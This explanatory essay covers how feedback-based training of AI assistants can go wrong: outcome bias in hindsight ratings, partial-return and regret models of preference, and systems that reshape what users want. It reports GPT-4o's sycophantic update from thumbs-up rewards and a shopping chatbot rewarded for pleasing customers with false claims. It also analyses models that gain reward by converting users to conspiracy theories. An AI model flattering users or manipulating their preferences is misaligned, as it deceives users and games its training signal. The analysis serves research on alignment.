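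The chatbot in that case had learned from what the researchers call partial hindsight, in which evaluators don't find out about all the options the customer turned down. With *oracle hindsight*, they get the full information. A simulation can supply this, but real customers seldom can, because they use only the dishwasher they bought.

### Good decisions with bad luck

Judging advice by its results is prone to *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate the same decision more highly when it turns out well, even if the result depended on luck. The classic experiments are in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988).

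In one of Baron and Hershey's cases, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated this decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had known the same facts in both versions. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings were also higher when the outcome was good.

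That sample was small, and each student saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who saw one version each. The gap between success and failure was larger. With the patient or physician making the decision, it was 0.77 standard deviations in one comparison and 1.1 in the other. It was still 0.64 among people who said outcomes should not count.

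Baron and Hershey found the same bias with simple gambles. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, people rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. When he took the $200, they rated that decision 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

Outcome bias can even lead people to trust the worse decision maker. In another experiment, students imagined a classmate choosing a deck of cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. The classmate drew from a deck with an unknown mix of colours, put the card back and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had fewer red ones, but not after a red card. When the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate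 choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less.

How much this matters for training depends on the data. If evaluators rated the advice to operate as the students rated the physician, and 8% of the patients died, the average rating would be 0.92 × 0.85 + 0.08 × (−0.05) = 0.78, only slightly below the 0.85 for a successful operation. Good and bad luck largely cancel out unless the data contain few cases or people whose operations went badly are more likely to send in a rating.

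Baron and Hershey also explain when it is reasonable to judge a decision by its outcome. If the evaluator doesn't know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is evidence of a bad decision, and that evidence is especially useful when the decision maker has a motive to deceive. The shopping chatbot fits this description well, because it has product data that the customer can't see and its training rewards it for pleasing her. Hindsight is much less useful when the adviser and user both know the odds, because the outcome then shows little beyond whether the user was lucky.

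### Reward obtained or best choice made

A developer who collects comparisons also has to decide what they measure. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, contrast two models of how people compare *segments*, which are short stretches of a system's behaviour:

- The *partial return* model assumes that people prefer the segment that collected more reward. The probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(reward₁ − reward₂).
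- The *regret* model assumes that people prefer the segment with the better decisions. The probability of preferring segment 1 is σ(regret₂ − regret₁).

Regret here means the expected reward that a choice gives up compared with the best choice available at the time. It isn't a feeling, and it differs from the regret rate in the shopping study. For each step, it equals V*(s) − Q*(s, a), where V*(s) is the expected reward from situation s if one chooses as well as possible, and Q*(s, a) is the expected reward if one first takes action a and then chooses as well as possible.

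With one unit of reward standing for £10, the original traveller has an expected reward of −8 if she buys insurance and −10 if she doesn't. Suppose she stays well.

| | Reward obtained | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bought insurance | −8 | 0 |
| Didn't buy it | 0 | 2 |

Under the partial return model, someone comparing these two segments will prefer not buying with probability σ(8), which is above 99.9%. Under the regret model, she will prefer buying with probability σ(2), or about 88%. A developer who assumes the wrong model will misread her answer. For example, if she judges decisions and says buying was better, a system built to treat her answer as a judgment of results could infer that she would rather have less money.

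Reward obtained is therefore an ex post standard, and regret is an ex ante one. Knox and colleagues prefer the regret model, partly because the partial return model can favour bad decisions that happen to turn out well, such as buying a winning lottery ticket. They prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, while comparisons based on partial return are not always enough.

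They also collected preferences from people and found that the regret model predicted them better. But the task involved no chance, so they didn't test how people judge lucky and unlucky choices. Without chance, the two models differ mainly in whether they take into account what happens next. In one of the paper's illustrations, one car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has collected more reward so far, but most people would prefer the second.

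Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either results or decisions, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Baron and Hershey's experiments suggest that asking clearly may not be enough, since people who meant to judge only the decision still gave weight to the result. The usual training method for language models doesn't settle the matter either. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that the method can be derived from either model of what people judge.

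The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision. Knox and colleagues accept that this is less true where people lack expertise. The customer who bought television B thought she had made the best choice, so asking her to judge the decision rather than the result would not have exposed the false claim.

### Ratings from real users

In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update to GPT-4o that showed how end-of-conversation ratings can go wrong outside the laboratory. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions.

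The few users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt something was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and began withdrawing it three days later. The company thinks several changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

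In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a gap between early and late ratings in more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They searched for conversations that might lead people to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really theirs or to actions that didn't fit their values. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. But when users appeared to have already acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted, they did so less often than average. Some of these users said they immediately regretted what they had done.

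Anthropic's summary describes the drop in ratings as a reversal, but the early and late ratings came from different conversations, so they don't show the same people changing their minds. Sharma and colleagues also identified the late cases partly by looking for expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising.

Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to have acted on them still gave favourable ratings. Later feedback can correct a mistake only if the user notices it. A customer can check whether her television has 8K resolution, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may take whatever happens next as further proof.

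Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each and used the model to pick the best. This did not much change how common such replies were. They recommend preference learning that takes long-term outcomes into account.

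A randomised trial provides better evidence that early and late measures can differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared chatbots that sought a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided one. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during conversations by about 2.5 percentage points more than the others did. This benefit shrank over repeated sessions, and the researchers found no improvement in psychosocial health. A developer who judged the chatbots by mood in the first session would have chosen the relationship-seeking version.

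*Retroactive Advantage Correction* (Raj, 2026) makes it easier to train on reviews and test results that arrive after a model has gone through several more rounds of training. The method stores the unfinished cases and applies a correction when each result comes in. On a small test problem, it reduced the bias caused by late feedback by a factor of up to 47.9. The paper addresses delays from queues and slow checks, not the months it could take for users to live with advice.

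*RELACE* (2026) uses outcomes to train agents on long tasks. After a task ends, the method adds the final result to the model's prompt and measures how this changes the probability the model assigns to each earlier action. The change helps estimate how much each action contributed to the result. The agent does not have the result while it is working, so it still has to choose under uncertainty. The method needs no human ratings, but it does need a score for the final result, which is much easier to define for a computer task than for relationship advice.

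## When the system changes what people want

A rating given in hindsight can correct a shopper's false beliefs about a television, but it is less useful if the adviser has changed her tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order fast food. The assistant will refuse if it follows her earlier preference and place the order if it follows her current one.

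Now suppose the developer trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. In training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health pleased her more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly but feeling content, so she rates the assistant highly. This outcome would have horrified her when she made her first request.

### New facts and new tastes

Alice might have changed her mind because a test showed that her health had improved. We can check whether this explains the reversal by asking what she would have wanted earlier if she had known the result. If she would have ordered the fast food then too, her tastes haven't changed, and the assistant can follow her later, better-informed preference. But if she simply cares less about her health than she used to, no new fact explains the reversal.

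Carroll and colleagues think a change in beliefs shouldn't normally count as a change in what someone wants. But existing methods of learning from feedback don't distinguish between beliefs, tastes, and temporary states such as hunger or a passing mood. People's answers also vary at random. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests giving different weights to a person's answers when their views have legitimately changed, and using methods that tolerate noise when the answers merely fluctuate.

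Knowing about a future change of taste settles some choices but not others. Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) describes two pension offers. Erik can pay an extra £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety, but by then he probably won't enjoy the rides. He presumably wants the rides only if he will enjoy them, so he can turn the offer down. Fernando can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. He still wants it to go to charity even though he knows he will change his mind, so that knowledge doesn't settle his choice.

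### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues let the person's reward function change, including in response to the system's actions. They write it as R_θ, where θ is the person's *cognitive state*, meaning everything that affects how they judge an action. They call this model a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. The same person can score the same action differently in different cognitive states, so the developer has to decide which score counts.

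In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his usual self.

| | Leave Bob alone | Show a conspiracy theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reward according to Bob's usual self | 10 | −100 |
| Reward according to Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts as his usual self and the system acts five times. If it always leaves him alone, he scores each step at 10, a total of 50. The total for always showing him conspiracy theories depends on who does the scoring:

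- *Initial reward* uses Bob's reward function at the start. His usual self scores each step at −100, a total of −500, so the system leaves him alone.
- *Real-time reward* uses his reward function at each step. He scores the first step at −100 and each of the other four at 100, a total of 300, so the system converts him.
- *Final reward* uses his reward function at the end. By then he is a conspiracy theorist and scores all five steps at 100, a total of 500, so the system converts him.

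Under real-time reward, converting Bob lowers the reward by 110 in the first step and raises it by 90 in each later step, so it increases the total if the system acts at least three times. Under final reward, it increases the total even if the system acts only once, because Bob, once converted, scores his own conversion at 100.

Initial reward protects Bob only because he started as his usual self. If the developer had collected his preferences while he was a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep showing him conspiracy material, and would convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

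A recommender system that maximises clicks over time roughly optimises real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard chatbot training roughly optimises final reward, because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when any flattery in it has already influenced them.

### Five more objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare five other objectives:

| Objective | How it scores Bob's case | Result |
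|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | By the reward function he would have had at each step without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Constrained real-time | By his reward function at each step, but the system may not alter how his preferences would have developed | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | By his current reward function, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone, unless he is already a conspiracy theorist |
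| Privileged | By whichever version of Bob the developer considers right | Depends on the developer |
| ParetoUD | By every version of Bob, each of whom must find the policy at least as good as leaving him alone | Leaves him alone |

Most of these objectives give the answer that people would generally want for Bob, but they do less well in other cases. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that maximises initial reward pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores each step at −10. The natural shifts objective does the same, because he would have kept his ambition without the system. So a system can have reason to change people's preferences even when its score ignores the preferences they end up with.

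Limiting a system to planning one step ahead doesn't prevent influence either. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted system will choose it. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon also lets a system benefit from influencing users slowly, as Bob's case shows.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is ParetoUD. UD stands for *unambiguous desirability*, the requirement that no version of the person does worse than if the system did nothing. Among the policies that meet this requirement, the system picks one for which no other qualifying policy would make one version of the person better off without making another worse off. The requirement rules out converting Bob, but it can also rule out useful help. Suppose Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise.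 While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. ParetoUD leaves her alone because the nudge is worse than doing nothing by her tired self's scores.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, so no formula that uses only these numbers can support nudging Diana but leaving Bob alone. The trainer's nudges may be paternalistic, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, but to decide whether they are, we need to know more than how each version of Diana scores them.

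The sizes of the numbers are also open to dispute. If Bob's usual self could score conversion at −1,000, real-time reward would no longer favour conversion over five steps. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and there is no obvious way to decide whose scale is right.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They doubt that a single correct objective exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of how to do it.

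### Do assistants change what people want?

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day trial they ran with OpenAI. The 981 participants in the analysis were randomly assigned to talk to ChatGPT every day about personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose an AI to talk to about personal issues and whether they would choose a human, and they could say yes to both.

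| Assigned topics | Would choose an AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone used ChatGPT for a month, so familiarity alone can't explain the difference between the groups. Part of the change may be learning. In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, participants spent five minutes talking with an AI or a human stranger about an emotional experience. Those who had asked for a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger.

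An assistant should respond to that kind of learning. But in the month-long trial, participants whose feelings ChatGPT had validated more often were also more likely to choose an AI afterwards. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if reassurance made people want more reassurance. The figures in the table also show only whom people said they would choose, not whom they turned to for support.

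An AI's influence on people's priorities can fade quickly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with a chatbot instructed to help them think without recommending anything. They then prioritised personal interests over social ones more than people who had read a fixed AI-written text. The gap had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI. A developer who measured people's values straight after the conversation would have recorded priorities that didn't last. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five-minute chats with a chatbot designed to shift moral judgements changed people's judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect.

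People's general wishes about AI seem more stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed people statements they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed in 2025 that the statements still reflected their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. However, it is easy to agree with one's own old statement, and a person can still want "honest" answers after changing her mind about what she wants to ask.

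Users' answers also depend on which of their interests a question brings to mind. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared a model's original replies with replies from a retrained version. Users favoured the original replies when asked only for their immediate preference. When asked to take self-discovery into account, they chose the retrained version's replies more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

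### Weighing past, present and future selves

Philosophers have studied the same problem in people choosing for themselves. Pettigrew argues that we should treat a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, and that a choice should maximise a weighted average of those selves' utilities.

One of his characters, Aneri, can train as a police officer or become a conservation officer. She values self-direction enough to find police work frustrating now, but people tend to adopt values that suit their jobs. Suppose police work is worth 2 to her present self and 8 to the self it would produce. Conservation wouldn't change her values and is worth 7 to her throughout. If her present self has weight w, police work scores 2w + 8(1 − w), which is more than 7 only if w is below one-sixth.

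If each of Aneri's 30 working years counted as a separate self with equal weight, her present self would have far less than a sixth of the total weight, and she should join the police. This seems acceptable when Aneri chooses the weights and the career. If an assistant chose for her, it could raise its score by steering her towards whichever job would make her easiest to satisfy. To prevent this, a developer could give less weight to values the system had produced, but would then also discount what a good teacher had helped someone to appreciate.

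Designers also need to decide how much weight to give a person's past preferences. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has lost all interest in music and now wants to study physics. A recommender that learned from her entire history would give music a large weight, even if no one had decided that it should.

Relying on the later self's preferences can also fail completely. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. She wants to wait, but if she conceived now, she would come to love that child and wouldn't wish for a different one. Her later approval is therefore a poor reason for not waiting. *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) gives the reverse case, in which someone will prefer being single if they marry and being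 married if they don't.

The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a different difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as becoming a parent, change people's values and can't be properly imagined beforehand. Someone who has never had a child can't say how good parenthood would be for her, so she has no utility to put into the average. An AI system could estimate one from the reports of many parents, but Paul thinks relying on such reports would make the choice less authentically her own.

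Governments face the same problem when they "nudge" people towards better choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment. As Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, Paul and Sunstein later worried that people may approve of a nudge only because it changed their values. Final reward has the same flaw, since people may approve of what an AI system did only because the system changed what they want.

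### When the earlier preference is the problem

A person's preferences may reflect bad circumstances even before an AI system influences them. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them. For example, a woman whose family never let girls attend school may sincerely say that she doesn't want an education.

The cautious objectives preserve preferences like hers. Under initial reward, the system serves the preferences she starts with, including her lack of interest. The same is true under the natural shifts objective if her circumstances would stay the same without the system. Under ParetoUD, her present self can veto an assistant that encourages her to study, just as Diana's tired self can veto the nudge.

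Overriding what she says is also risky, because a developer may mistake an unfamiliar way of life for a damaged one. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many adapted preferences are rational, as long as the person endorses them on reflection. An assistant could tell her about a free course without pressing her to take it. That would still influence her, but she could reflect on her preference knowing she had a real alternative.

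### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards that suit its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. The system would use preferences as evidence of how to meet those standards, not as the target. They think chatbot training already works partly this way, because annotators usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether they personally want it.

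For a general assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. A good assistant doesn't assume that it knows what someone wants, and it leaves hard choices to them. It recognises that a person's values can matter more than an immediate request. It lets those values change through exploration, reflection, deliberate effort or even drift, without manipulating or restricting the person. It also refuses to help them harm others.

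When Alice asks for fast food, such an assistant might remind her of her earlier instruction, ask whether she has changed her mind, and place the order if she has. A standard also lets a system treat Bob and Diana differently despite their identical numbers, because the system can consider that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually good for people.

But somebody has to write the standard and decide what counts as manipulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate these points, and they expect norms to be easier to agree on than a way to rank all possible consequences. If people can't agree, developers could use terms that everyone would hypothetically accept, or let each party run its own system where this does little harm to others.

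The date of the agreement matters too. Suppose that before anyone had used a companion chatbot, people agreed that such chatbots must encourage users to see their friends. After five years of daily use, a majority might vote to drop the rule. These voters would know much more about living with the chatbots, but using them might also have changed how much the voters wanted to see their friends. Society would then face Alice's problem. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that values also shift between generations and after abrupt changes in people's environment, so keeping the original rule forever isn't a neutral choice either.

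*Position* (2026) proposes that AI systems meet a minimum standard of being competent, accurate, honest and law-abiding, whatever people prefer, and adapt to people's values only within those limits. If the material is false, this would protect Bob even if he came to enjoy it. But the standard doesn't settle whether an assistant should order Alice's meal, since it could honestly and lawfully order it or refuse. Legislators could also change what the standard requires by changing the law.

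*Constructive Alignment* proposes regulating how preferences change, for instance by limiting a system's influence and requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection. The paper acknowledges that this leaves open which changes count as improvements. It argues that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows, so an AI companion that someone talks to every day for years would need stronger safeguards than a tool used once to translate a menu.
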